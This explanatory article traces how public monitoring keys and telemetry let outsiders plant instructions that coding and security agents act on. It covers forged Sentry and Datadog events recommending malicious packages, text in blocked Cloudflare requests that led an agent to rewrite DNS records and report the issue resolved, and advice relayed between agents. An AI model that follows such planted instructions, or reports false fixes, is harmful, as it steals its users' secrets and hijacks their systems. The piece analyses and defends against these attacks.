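# How exposed tokens and monitoring data turn automated agents into an attack path

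## Tokens, monitoring services and the agents that read them

When one program requests something from another over the internet, it usually has to present a token, or credential. This is a string of characters that proves what its holder may do at a given service, such as read a database or charge a customer's card. Many companies call their tokens API keys, after the application programming interface (API), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. Often the string is the only proof required. In *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*, a guide on Google's cloud blog, Leonid Yankulin warns that anyone can use such a key because it isn't tied to its owner's identity.

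Token theft is an old problem. A newer one arises because many software teams let agents read error reports, logs and bug reports, and act on them. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a command line or a cloud service, to carry out a task. Strangers write some of the text that agents read, and by wording it well they can sometimes get an agent to run commands on the team's machines without breaking into anything.

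The example here is a small online tea shop. It has two engineers, keeps its code on GitHub (a site where developers store and share code), takes card payments through a payment company, and pays a monitoring company to collect its error reports.

### Secret, public and short-lived tokens

The shop's payment token is a secret stored on the shop's server, where one program uses it to charge cards and issue refunds. A thief with a copy can also issue refunds until the engineers rotate the token, which means replacing it and invalidating the old one.

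The token for error reports has to work differently, because the code that reports errors runs in each visitor's browser, and visitors can read anything the browser downloads. Monitoring companies therefore issue public write keys, which let the holder send data to the service but not read any. One example is the Data Source Name, or DSN, issued by the monitoring company Sentry, whose *Data Source Name (DSN)* page describes it as safe to keep public for this reason. Anyone can use such a key, so the shop cannot be sure who wrote the reports sent with it.

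Short-lived tokens are a third approach. A program proves its identity each time it has work to do and receives a token that expires soon afterwards. Anyone who copies the token can do everything it permits, but only until it expires. Ordinary API keys have no such limit. DoiT, a cloud services company, points out that Google's have no expiry by default and no identity attached. It recommends that servers prove who they are through identity federation, in which one system accepts another's proof of identity, so that nobody has to store a long-lasting key.

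Secret tokens end up in public more often than one might expect. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) examined about 10 million websites as a browser loads them, picked out some two million strings that looked like tokens, and tested them with harmless requests to the companies that had issued them. Only 1,748 worked, but this is a lower bound because the team tested tokens for 14 services and had seen 557 types of token. Of the exposures, 84% were in JavaScript, the language of programs that run in web pages, and 62% of those were in bundles, the files that build tools make by combining a team's source code. The tea shop could easily make this mistake. An engineer correctly keeps the payment token in a settings file, but the build tool copies it into the script that every visitor downloads, where a scan of the source code would not find it.

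The exposed tokens had been public for 12 months on average. When Demir and colleagues wrote to the owners, half the exposures disappeared from the web pages within two weeks, but the number of working tokens fell by only 26%. Deleting a token from a page does little good if the token still works, because archives and caches keep old copies. Nearly six months after the first emails, 660 of 1,175 tokens were still valid.

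Figures from code repositories are similar. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) during 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, also reports that commits grew by 43% over the same year, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. More worryingly, more than 64% of the tokens that the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026.

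### One error, from the browser to the engineer

Running software continually produces data about itself, which engineers call telemetry. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises this data, lists traces, metrics and logs as types of telemetry. A log is a series of dated lines about events, a metric is a number followed over time, and a trace records the path of one request through several programs. Error reports are also telemetry. The code that emits telemetry rarely stores or displays it. OpenTelemetry leaves both jobs to other tools, including those that monitoring companies provide.

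Suppose a customer of the tea shop leaves the postcode blank and clicks "pay", and the page's script fails. The reporting code in the page catches the failure and assembles a report containing the error message, the line of code that failed, the browser's version, the address of the page and perhaps what the customer typed. It sends the report to the monitoring company along with the public write key. The company's servers check the key, file the report under the shop's project and group it with similar reports. Once enough of these have arrived, the servers post an alert in the engineers' chat. An engineer opens the alert, reads the report, finds the bug and fixes it. This whole path, from collection through storage and alerts to the engineer, is called a monitoring pipeline.

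Nearly everything in that report came from the visitor's machine. A stranger can copy the key from the page and report an error that never happened, in whatever words they like. Server logs have a milder form of the same weakness because they record the web addresses people request and the browser names sent with those requests, both of which outsiders can choose.

For years, forged error reports hardly mattered. One might waste an engineer's morning, but if it recommended running an unfamiliar program, the engineer would probably wonder why an error message contained advice. That doubt was an unlisted security measure.

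### An agent in place of the engineer

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside services and data. Its documentation compares it to a USB-C port, which connects many devices through one type of plug. In MCP, the application the user works in is called the host. The host creates a client for each connection, and each client exchanges messages with one server, which offers tools and data from a particular service. The host is responsible for enforcing security rules and obtaining the user's consent.

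One of the tea shop's engineers now connects a coding agent to the monitoring company's MCP server. Sentry hosts such a server and says it gives AI tools direct access to issues, errors and projects. According to a setup guide that Sentry rates as suitable for beginners, within 15 minutes an agent will be able to pull issues, read the traces and logs, find the cause and apply the fix.

The engineer types a request to look at the open errors and fix the worst one. The model picks a tool for listing errors, and the host passes the call to the server. The server returns the text of the reports. The host adds that text to the model's context, the running document that holds the engineer's request and that the model uses to work out its next step. The model then produces another tool call, perhaps to edit a file or run a command on the engineer's laptop.

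Text that a stranger can send to the monitoring service with the public write key now reaches a program that can run commands, although neither the key nor the service has changed.

If a stranger's report contains instructions, the model may follow them as if the engineer had given them. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker leaves text where the agent will read it instead of typing to the agent directly. For example, a planted report could describe a plausible error and list installing a certain package as the known fix. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project concedes in a March 2026 blog post that language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has embedded in a web page or a calendar event. Some models may still refuse embedded instructions most of the time, and how often they refuse can be measured.

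The same post discusses a rule of thumb that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": an agent is open to data theft when it can read private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Researchers created all three conditions from ordinary parts, using a malicious event description, a calendar server and a tool for running code. The code tool mattered most. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, a single planted instruction can be enough to make an agent with unrestricted command-line access send data out, whether or not that access came through MCP. The danger also depends on which tools are combined in a session. A tool for reading error reports is harmless by itself, and a command line is more or less harmless if only the engineer's own requests can reach it.

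The July 2026 MCP specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), recommends that a human should always be able to deny a tool call, but it does not require any particular way of asking. According to the project's March post, developers who build autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, which limits what a program can access. A prompt asking permission to install a package may be of little help even to a diligent engineer if the agent has just explained that the package will fix the bug.

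The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) describes MCP as the de facto standard and finds that its adoption has outpaced its security model. Authorization is optional, and the core specification does not require tokens to expire or be rotated. The guidance also warns that when one agent's output becomes another's input, the second agent may mistake passive content for instructions, so a planted sentence can affect agents beyond the one that first read it.

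Connecting agents to services also creates more tokens that can leak. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid. It partly blames setup guides that tell people to paste keys into those files.

### Build machines and packages

An agent or a planted program can do harm on an engineer's laptop or on the machines that build software, which often hold more tokens.

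When the tea shop's engineers change their code, a continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipeline automatically builds the site, tests it and releases it. The machine that carries out these steps is called a runner, and is often a rented computer that exists only for that job. The runner needs one token to fetch the code and another to update the live site, and anything that runs on it can try to use them. The steps also write logs, which anyone can read in public projects, so a step that prints a token exposes it to everyone, as happened in the tj-actions compromise of 2025.

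Most of the code that the runner handles comes from outside sources such as package registries, which are public stores of ready-made software. Examples are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A modest site may depend on hundreds of packages, and its engineers have never heard of most of them because other packages brought them in. Some packages include an install script, a small program that runs automatically during installation with the permissions of the person or agent installing the package. This is why the forged error report above recommended a package. If the agent installs it, the stranger can run code on the engineer's laptop without having to fool the model again.

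The tea shop also publishes its postcode checker on npm and keeps a publish token, which lets the holder release new versions. A thief with that token could release a version with a malicious install script to every site that uses the checker. Trusted publishing removes the stored token because the registry instead accepts a short-lived proof that the release comes from the right pipeline. The checker's users can protect themselves by pinning, which means fixing a dependency to one exact version, ideally by a hash (a fingerprint computed from the contents), so that new releases are not installed automatically.

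The working tokens that Demir and colleagues found on ordinary web pages included 119 for GitHub. Together, these gave write access to 9,720 repositories, the folders in which GitHub keeps each project's code. Some gave access to none, and one gave access to 3,496. Twenty of the tokens could alter CI/CD pipelines, and 20 could publish packages. GitGuardian analysed 6,943 machines hit by Shai-Hulud 2, a supply-chain attack in November 2025 that stole tokens and uploaded them to GitHub. It found 33,185 different secrets, and 59% of the machines were CI/CD runners.

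### Google API keys and Gemini

So far, a public key has been harmless on its own. Whether it stays harmless depends on the service that accepts it, which can change after the key has been published.

Google's API keys are the clearest example. For over a decade Google told developers that many of these keys were not secrets, and its instructions for Google Maps had them paste the key into the page. Google still describes the keys for Firebase, its platform for building apps, as fine to include in code, because they only identify a project for billing and quotas while separate rules guard the data. Google's keys are mainly used to load a map or reach an app's backend, so they are not quite public write keys, but the reasoning for exposing them was the same, that a stranger who copied one would gain very little.

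Google later let developers use the same kind of key for its Gemini language models. *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, by Joe Leon, published by the company Truffle Security in February 2026, describes how this exposed existing keys. By default, a new key worked for every API enabled in the same project. If the tea shop had made a key three years ago for the map on its contact page, and a colleague enabled Gemini in that project last month to try out a chatbot, the key would now also work for Gemini, with no warning from Google. Anyone who copied it could read files the shop had uploaded to Gemini and run the models at the shop's expense.

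To see how common this was, Leon searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys that also gave access to Gemini. The count does not show how many projects had private files to steal, or how many keys someone had already abused. The owners included banks, security companies and Google. One key had been on the public site of a Google product since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

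Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. After seeing examples from its own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December, asked for the full list of keys and began to block them from Gemini. It had not finished fixing the underlying problem when Truffle Security's 90-day deadline passed in February.

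Google made that repair in stages. From 7 May 2026 it blocked unrestricted keys that had long been idle, and Google (2026) announced that Gemini would refuse every unrestricted key from 19 June. It also introduced "auth keys", which each belong to a specific service account and by default work only for Gemini, and scheduled Gemini to stop accepting all older keys in September. Google now tells developers in its documentation to treat a Gemini key like a password.

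Some owners learned of the change from their bills. A developer who posted *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours* on Google's forum traced the charges to a public Firebase key without restrictions. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) repeats one account of $82,000 in charges over 48 hours and another of a million dollars, which is based on a message in the company's chat group. The victims reported these sums themselves, and the largest may be unreliable, but the mechanism is not in doubt.

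Restricting the tea shop's key to Maps alone would have kept it harmless, but some restrictions allowed more than they appeared to. In May 2024 Firebase restricted the unrestricted keys it had created automatically, limiting each one to the Firebase services and any others the project had enabled at the time. If a project already used Gemini, those keys would still have had access to it.

No agent took part in this, but the tea shop's two public keys became unsafe to publish in related ways. Google expanded what the map key could do. The error-reporting key could do no more than before, but the shop connected an agent to the error reports, so a report could now trigger more. In both cases, the advice to publish the key had been sound when the shop followed it.

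### Three conditions to check

An outsider can turn a team's automation against it when three conditions hold together:

1. The outsider can write to a channel, such as error reports or an issue tracker, or holds a token.
2. An agent or script reads that channel, or uses what arrives through the token, automatically.
3. That agent or script has power worth stealing: it can run commands, read private data, spend money or release software.

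Before the tea shop had an agent, it met only the first condition, because an engineer read every report. An agent that summarises errors and has no other tools meets the first two, and the worst it can do is mislead whoever reads the summary. The Google case fits less neatly, because the automatic part was Gemini accepting the key, and the power was access to the project's files and budget.

The conditions can also be partly met. Requiring an engineer to approve each command weakens the second condition, if the engineer reads the commands. Egress control, which limits the outside addresses that a machine or agent may contact, weakens the third because it leaves stolen data fewer ways out. An assessment of an agent's power has to include every token it can reach on its machine, even those nobody meant to give it.

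## Fake error reports sent to Sentry, 2026

In June 2026 Tenet Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI agents, showed that all three conditions held at once inside real companies. Its researchers sent fake errors to Sentry using other organisations' public keys and waited for coding agents to read them. Tenet's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that more than 100 agents followed the planted instructions to download and run a small program. The program was harmless, but a malicious one would have had the same access. Tenet called the technique "agentjacking".

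The name "Agentjacking" predates the experiment. A Tenet Security product sheet that was online by March 2026 already offers protection against attacks of that name, which it describes as arriving through emails and customer records. The company launched commercially on 17 June, and SiliconANGLE (2026) presented the research as the lead-up to the launch. I don't think this casts much doubt on the mechanism, since each step follows from the ordinary behaviour of Sentry and of coding agents.

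The numbers need a closer reading, however, and nearly everything public about Sentry's side of the argument also comes from Tenet.

### Why the key is in the page

The reporting code in a website or app uses an address called a DSN to find where to send events. The DSN contains the protocol, a public key, a server name and a project number. Without one, the code sends nothing. The format still allows a secret key, but Sentry has effectively retired it and plans to ignore it altogether.

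Customers have worried about the visible key for years, and the answer has stayed the same. Sentry's *My DSN key is publicly visible is this a security vulnerability* says that it is not. In an older thread on Sentry's forum, *DSN private/public*, the reply to a similar question says that the worst a stranger could do is send events, and that all analytics services have this problem.

Sentry concedes in its documentation that anyone can send any information to a project, but calls such abuse "a rare occurrence". It suggests blocking the sender's internet address or replacing the DSN. These remedies make sense against somebody who floods a project with junk, but do little against somebody who needs only one event to get through. That person can send it from another address, and the replacement DSN has to go into the public page like the old one. Replacing the DSN is even harder for phone apps,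 because copies that customers have already installed keep the old one, and revoking it also cuts off their genuine reports.

Sentry's page still described such abuse as rare on 23 October 2026, more than four months after Tenet's disclosure.

Sentry also recommends separate projects, each with its own DSN, for a site's browser code and server code, and this happens to help. The tea shop's server DSN never has to leave the server, so a stranger who has only read the page cannot forge events in that project. An agent that reads only the server's errors is therefore safer, but not entirely safe, because a genuine server error may quote whatever a visitor typed into a form.

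### From a forged event to a command

A stranger could use the tea shop's DSN to report a payment failure that never happened. Sentry would store this event with the genuine ones. The stranger would not need to access the shop's own systems at any point.

The rest of the attack depends on the event's wording. Error messages are free text, because programs fail in too many ways for a fixed list. Tenet's researchers put Markdown text in the error message and in the names of the context entries, the labelled details that accompany an error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. Markdown uses punctuation marks to format text as headings or code.

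When an agent requests the event, Sentry's MCP server returns those fields inside its own layout, with the sender's headings displayed as headings in the response. Tenet's event had a section called "Resolution", styled like advice from Sentry, which recommended a command that would fetch a package from npm and run it. The model receives the whole response as one run of text, and an engineer reading it raw would have trouble telling Sentry's words from the sender's.

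The fake report has no effect until the engineer asks the agent for help. In Tenet's example, the engineer asks it to fix the unresolved Sentry issues. Sentry suggests similar requests on the set-up page for its MCP server, such as finding all unresolved crashes in an app, or diagnosing an issue and proposing solutions. The page covers three widely used coding agents, Claude Code (made by Anthropic), Cursor and Codex (made by OpenAI). The May 2026 version did not warn that strangers can write the text of an event. The engineer has to log in, so Sentry knows who is reading the errors, but the login doesn't establish who wrote them.

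The agent then reads the false resolution and runs the command from its own command line; Sentry's server has only returned text. Barak Sternberg, one of Tenet's founders, told TechSpective (2026) that this manipulation works when it looks like a diagnostic step, and that people wrongly picture it as someone typing "forget your instructions" into a chat window. On Sternberg's account, the agent sees what seems to be a real problem, reasons towards a fix and treats the planted command as the result of its own investigation. That would explain why Tenet's written warnings to distrust outside data failed to stop it. This is a plausible interpretation of the agents' behaviour, but the warnings failed whether or not it is correct.

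### Why the command has the developer's rights

Operating systems mostly base a program's permissions on which user started it. The tea shop's engineer starts the agent, the agent starts the command, and the command starts the downloaded package, so all three run under the engineer's account. If the engineer can open a file without typing a password, the package usually can too.

Tenet Security's list of what is exposed on a developer's machine includes environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits from whatever started it and which often hold tokens. It expects these to include keys for Amazon's cloud, GitHub tokens and Sentry tokens. It also lists the passwords saved by git, the tool that developers use to track changes to code, and the addresses of private repositories. In the tea shop's case, the package could read the payment token in the settings file and the publish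 token for the postcode checker.

Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the technique worked on Windows, on macOS and in automated cloud pipelines, where the package would have the runner's permissions rather than a person's.

The agent's own connection to Sentry can also be useful to an attacker. Sentry asks customers who run it on their own servers for a token that can both read and write projects, teams and events. An agent under an attacker's influence could presumably use that token to alter the company's monitoring without downloading a package. Tenet's test did not need this route, but a team that assumes its agent can only read errors should check which permissions it granted.

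### Why security tools raised no alarm

Tenet calls the sequence an "Authorized Intent Chain". Hackread quotes the company's summary: "Every action in the chain is authorized". Tenet argues that security products look for unauthorised behaviour, which this attack does not involve.

The tea shop's defences don't stop the attack. The firewall inspects traffic entering the shop's network, but the forged event goes to Sentry's servers. Access controls let the agent read the shop's errors because the engineer logged it in. Endpoint detection software monitors the laptop for signs of malicious programs, but fetching a package from npm is normal activity for a coding tool. The engineer never wanted that particular package, but the access rules only cover what the account may do, and it is allowed to take each of these steps.

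The argument so far is sound, but the experiment gives less support to the further claim in Tenet's first post that the attack is "invisible to every security control". Poran (2026), Tenet's technology chief, puts it as "Controls that fired: zero" in the abstract of an October 2026 talk. The package used in the experiment was harmless. VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* reports that Tenet says it collected limited metadata and did not steal secrets. A thief's package would open credential files and send their contents to an unfamiliar server, which some monitoring software is designed to detect. The lack of alerts in the experiment is therefore weak evidence about how the same software would respond to a harmful package.

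A control can also break the chain without recognising an attack, as command approval and egress control can.

### What the figures count

The press repeated three numbers from Tenet's research, often in the same sentence, and they measure different things.

The largest figure, 2,388, is the number of organisations for which Tenet found a valid DSN that would let a stranger submit events. *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026), an article on the news site Forkast, reports that 71 of them were in the top million of Tranco, a ranking of popular websites that researchers often use. That is 3%, so most of the organisations were probably small or little visited. The count is a minimum because Tenet could include only organisations whose DSNs it found.

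A forged report does little harm unless an agent is connected to the project, and a project can have an exposed DSN without a connected agent. Many agents do read Sentry's data. Sentry said that its MCP server passed 30 million requests a month soon after launch. But one busy agent can make thousands of requests, so that total can't be used to work out how many of the 2,388 organisations had connected an agent.

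According to Tenet's first post, more than 100 agents ran the test package. Hackread and, in October, Poran instead reported that agents at more than 100 organisations ran it. Those counts would differ if some organisations had several agents. This is still the most informative of the three numbers, because each case required every step from the forged event to a running program to work. If all of these organisations were among the 2,388, at least 4% of the exposed organisations had an agent that would read a stranger's event and act on it. The true share could be much higher, since Tenet may not have tried them all.

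The best-known case involves a technology company worth about $250 billion. CPO Magazine wrote that a single injection reportedly took over all of the company's coding agents. TechSpective, which interviewed Sternberg, mentions one agent, which is the safer reading.

The 85% success rate is the hardest figure to interpret, because accounts disagree about what it is a percentage of:

- Infosecurity Magazine applies it to the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.
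- Callahan applies it in July to Claude Code alone.
- Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34*, a report on Tenet's talk at the hacker conference in August, applies it to tests across more than 100 organisations.
- Hyrax's *Agentjacking is operational* (2026), from a company that sells checks on agents' code, attaches it in its summary to all 2,388 exposed organisations, though its text then gives the smaller group.

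The last of these is certainly wrong, since 85% of 2,388 would be about 2,030 organisations and Tenet has never reported anything close to that. Callahan's August version is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. If Tenet had tested about 100 organisations and succeeded at 85% of them, it would have reached about 85, but it reports more than 100. To reach that many at an 85% success rate, it would have had to test at least 118.

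Tenet also could not have reliably calculated the 85% success rate from companies it could not observe, because it had no way to count the failures there. It would have learned of a success when the package ran and reported back, but silence could have meant that the agent refused, that the engineer stopped it, that no agent read the event or that the company had no agent. The rate therefore most likely comes from trials on machines that Tenet controlled or could observe, and most likely describes how often an agent ran the command once it had read the event. None of these accounts gives the number of trials or a result for each agent, so the 85% does not support a comparison between Claude Code and Cursor or a prediction of what a newer model would do.

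On that reading, the 85% covers only the last part of the chain. Suppose, roughly, that one in ten of the exposed organisations lets an agent read its Sentry errors and run commands. That is about 240 organisations, and at 85% an attacker would succeed at about 200 of them. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the result changes in proportion to it. Two hundred break-ins would still be an excellent return for a criminal, because the messages cost almost nothing to send.

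### Whether the organisations had agreed

Tenet describes the tests as controlled. VPNCentral reports that the company restricted what its package collected and attached responsible-disclosure headers, which identify traffic as coming from security researchers. These precautions limit the harm to recipients, but they don't show that the recipients had agreed to take part. Headers that identify the sender are most useful to people who weren't expecting the event.

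Tenet's published descriptions don't make clear whether the organisations had agreed to the test, which matters for both the evidence and the ethics. If they had, some may have set up an agent specifically for it, and the results would be weaker evidence of how companies ordinarily work. If they had not, the results come from everyday practice, but Tenet got them by running its code on other people's machines without permission.

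Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June and published the first version of its account only six days later, on 9 June, whereas Truffle Security had given Google 90 days over the Gemini keys. Hackread says the validation period ended on 17 June, the day the company launched, which would mean Tenet was still testing for a week after it had described the attack in public.

### Who should fix it

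Tenet says Sentry's leadership replied on the day of the report, acknowledged the problem and declined to fix its root cause. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* quotes the phrase Tenet attributes to Sentry, "technically not defensible". Callahan reports that by 12 June Sentry had added a service-wide filter that blocked one string from Tenet's test events. Tenet objects that the filter stops one wording of the attack but the method still works, which is true of any filter that looks for a fixed string.

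A fix at the point where events enter Sentry would protect every customer at once, including those who never hear of the problem, but it is hard to see what that fix would be. Sentry could require a secret with each event, but the browser would have to hold the secret, and any visitor could read it. Sentry could reject events that contain commands or advice, but genuine errors often contain both, because many programming tools respond to a failure by printing a command that might repair it. A filter strict enough to stop a careful forger would also discard reports that customers pay Sentry to keep. Sentry's refusal to fix the problem at this point therefore seems justified.

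The case is stronger at the MCP server, which Sentry also runs. Unlike the model, the software there has a record of which words came from the event and which from Sentry's own layout. Sentry could strip the formatting from anything an outsider can write, or return it in a separate field marked as untrusted. The false "Resolution" would then no longer look like official advice. The text would still be persuasive, and Tenet's agents ran the command even after explicit warnings about untrusted data, so a label might achieve little by itself. But either change would take little work, and the argument that nobody can defend the intake does not apply to the MCP server.

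Sentry apparently left the server alone because it expects a person to be watching. VPNCentral notes that the server's code repository describes it as intended for coding agents with a human in the loop, and that Sentry left the fix to the companies that make the models. If an engineer reads each command before it runs, a false resolution is only bad advice, but many engineers do not work that way. Sentry also sells its own debugging agent, Seer, which Forkast reports Tenet also compromised with planted events.

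Tenet wants the fix in the agent's runtime, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, and it sells products of this kind. A runtime can block a command even when a fake report has led the model to issue it. This fix would also cover sources other than Sentry. The Next Web notes that support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation carry the same risk, and Tenet attributes the weakness to how agents treat tool output rather than to any single product. Tenet and Sentry are closer than headlines about Sentry's refusal suggest, since both want the problem handled downstream of Sentry.

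A runtime still needs a way to identify which commands to refuse. Sternberg told TechSpective that distinguishing a legitimate new package from a malicious one requires knowledge of the business that no AI laboratory has. Anthropic knows too little about a customer's circumstances to secure each session, and Sentry cannot see what an agent does with an error report after it leaves Sentry's servers. Sternberg compares the situation to the early years of cloud computing, before providers and customers had settled who was responsible for what.

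The disagreement makes vulnerable agents harder for companies to find. Callahan reports that the attack has no CVE, the catalogue number the security industry gives to a known flaw in a particular product. Many companies find out what to repair by scanning their software for these numbers, and such a scan will not detect an agent that reads forged errors. In June, CPO Magazine reported that it was unclear whether anyone had used the technique maliciously, and in an October talk Poran still relied on the figures from Tenet's own tests.

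For now, teams like the tea shop's have to do this work. Sternberg advises them to list where their agents operate and what data those agents read, starting with the tools that bring in text from outside the company.

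## Planted alerts in Datadog and blocked requests in Cloudflare, 2026

Two months after the Sentry experiment, Tenet showed that such a list should also include security tools. On 9 August 2026, at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas, Sternberg, Poran and their colleague Ron Bobrov demonstrated attacks through Datadog (another monitoring service) and Cloudflare (whose network sits between many websites and their visitors). In another attack through Sentry, they used one agent to mislead another. Tenet calls these attacks "Ghostjacking".

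In all of these attacks, as in June, an agent uses its legitimate access to do what a stranger's text recommends. The attacks differ in how the text reaches the agent. The Datadog attack relies on a public key much like Sentry's. The Cloudflare attack needs no key, because the firewall records the stranger's text. In the new Sentry attack, the text reaches the coding agent as advice from Seer, Sentry's debugging agent.

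### A false alert in Datadog

Datadog stores logs from its customers' servers and can also collect them from visitors' browsers. It issues a public write key, called a client token, for browser logging. Anyone can copy this token and use it to forge log entries, as with Sentry's DSN.

In Tenet's demonstration, the entry was written to look like an urgent diagnostic alert. An engineer asked Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, to check for errors. The agent read the alert and ran the recommended command, which downloaded and started a malicious package, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*.

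SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that the attack also sent out cloud credentials and other secrets from the agent's environment. Tenet's package in June had collected only limited metadata, so this attack demonstrated the damage more fully. The press reports don't mention any security software on the test machine, so it's unclear whether such software would detect the theft.

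Tenet found more than 2,700 client tokens on websites. A site must give every browser the token to collect logs from browsers, so the count mostly reflects websites using Datadog as intended. SC Media nevertheless calls the tokens leaked, and SecurityWeek describes them as routinely left in the open. Some were in response headers, the technical details a server sends along with a page, so an engineer who checks only the page's scripts could miss one.

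As with the exposed DSNs, the count doesn't show how many owners let an agent read their logs, and one company may own several tokens. The accounts of the talk give no success rate for the Datadog attack.

### A blocked request in Cloudflare

Cloudflare sells a web application firewall (WAF), which inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. It records each blocked request so that the site's owners can investigate. The record includes the User-Agent header, a line of text that normally gives the browser's name and version but that the sender can set to anything.

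Tenet's attack starts with a request that the firewall is sure to block. In place of a browser name, the request carries text that imitates a security scanner's output and reports a problem with the site's domain. The firewall blocks the request and records the text verbatim. When an analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent mistakes the false problem for a real one and "fixes" it.

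The fix changes the site's DNS (Domain Name System) records, which computers use to find the machine behind a name such as the tea shop's web address. In the demonstration, an agent in Cursor changed the record that holds the site's numerical address and added a record that makes one name an alias for another. It then told the analyst that it had resolved the issue. SC Media reports that the changes would let the attacker reroute the site's visitors and email.

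For the tea shop, this could be worse than losing the payment token. Customers who typed the usual address would arrive at the attacker's copy of the checkout and enter their card details there. The attacker could also use the shop's email to reset its passwords at other services.

An agent that reads ordinary server logs could see the same text in a request that nobody blocked, because those logs also record browser names. The block therefore matters less than suggested by the talk's title, which began "Your WAF Blocked Us, That Was The Exploit", and by Tenet's emphasis on Cloudflare managing the blocking rule. The block helps the attacker mainly by placing the text among the events that a security analyst is likely to ask about. Cloudflare can hardly leave the text out of those events, because investigators need to know what an attacker sent.

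The agent's permissions matter more. Cursor had two connections to Cloudflare through MCP, one for reading event data and one for changing the account. With only the read connection, it could have done no more than pass a false finding to the analyst. Jeff Brown, an adviser at the security research firm IANS, says in the firm's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) that once an agent can read a security log and change live systems, "every field an outsider can write to becomes a command line".

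The Cloudflare attack also gets around a safeguard that works well against the others. Tenet's first recommendation, as listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, is to deny agents outbound network access by default. This stops the other attacks from downloading the malicious package and stealing data, but the Cloudflare attack does neither. The agent contacts only Cloudflare, which it must be allowed to reach to do its job. Tenet's second recommendation, human approval for every command, can stop the attack only if it also covers changes the agent makes through MCP tools, because the attack doesn't use the laptop's command line.

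### Nine times out of ten

The demonstration used Cursor, but the published success rate comes from Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Tenet says the Cloudflare attack worked nine times out of ten on Cloudflare's recommended set-up, which SC Media reports as 90%.

The press reports don't give the number of trials, so the precision of the success rate is unclear. If Tenet succeeded in nine of ten trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 55% to above 99%. With 90 successes in 100 trials, it would run from about 82% to 95%. Either result would show that the attack often works on this model, but ten trials would be too few to compare Claude Code with another agent or the Cloudflare attack with June's 85%.

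An attacker may not need a high success rate. Blocked requests cost almost nothing to send, and a security team may ask its agent to review them every day. If the agent obeyed the planted text in one review out of five, and the reviews were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten reviews would be 89%. Real reviews aren't fully independent, because a model that refuses a text once is more likely to refuse it again, but the attacker can change the wording. Tenet reports that it used one AI session to develop an attack on another by learning from the second session's refusals.

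In June, Tenet's package ran on machines at real companies. By contrast, PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all the August attacks as controlled laboratory tests, with no confirmed use against a live system. It also warns against applying the success rate to every model or deployment. PointGuard AI sells controls for agents, so it has little reason to play down the danger. A laboratory was also the right place for these tests, since redirecting a real company's website would have done real harm.

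A laboratory test can show that an agent with these permissions will change the DNS records, but not how often companies grant those permissions to agents.

### Advice from Seer to a second agent

In June, the coding agent read the forged error report directly. In the August version, Cursor queries Sentry's MCP server about an error, and Seer analyses the forged report before Cursor receives an answer. Seer accepts the report's false resolution and includes it in its analysis. Cursor treats the resolution as Seer's own finding and runs the attacker's package. According to SC Media, the coding agent could also be Codex.

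Tenet calls this "agent-to-agent lateral movement". In security, lateral movement means an intruder moving from one machine to another inside a network. The comparison is a little misleading, because the attacker doesn't need to take control of Seer. Seer does its normal work on false evidence and passes its answer to the next agent.

The extra step weakens one of the more promising fixes for the original attack, which was for Sentry's MCP server to mark event text as untrusted. Once Seer has restated the advice in its own analysis, the server can no longer separate the stranger's text from Seer's. Sentry could mark everything Seer writes as untrusted, but customers use Seer for advice they can act on, and agents and engineers would have little reason to heed a warning that appeared on all of it.

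Sentry could instead check Seer's recommendations, for example by comparing any package they include with those the customer's project already uses and asking a person about unfamiliar ones. This would sometimes delay a genuine repair, since some bugs require a new package, but Sentry would not need to know who first suggested the package.

The attack also works if the tea shop's engineers keep raw error reports away from their coding agent and let it read only Seer's conclusions. Seer runs on Sentry's side and can't run commands on the engineer's laptop, but it passes its conclusions to the coding agent, which can. If the engineers checked each agent separately, neither would appear to combine a stranger's text with the power to act on it, even though the two together do. Tenet's demonstration is an example of what the National Security Agency had warned about in May.

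Human approval may also become less reliable. An engineer who would question an unfamiliar package in a raw error message has more reason to accept it when Sentry's own debugging tool appears to have found the cause and recommended the fix.

### How many companies are exposed

Infosecurity Magazine opens its report by claiming that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. It probably bases this on figures given later in the report, that 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, or about 210 and 240 companies. Those figures cover all customers, and a company can use either service without connecting an agent to it.

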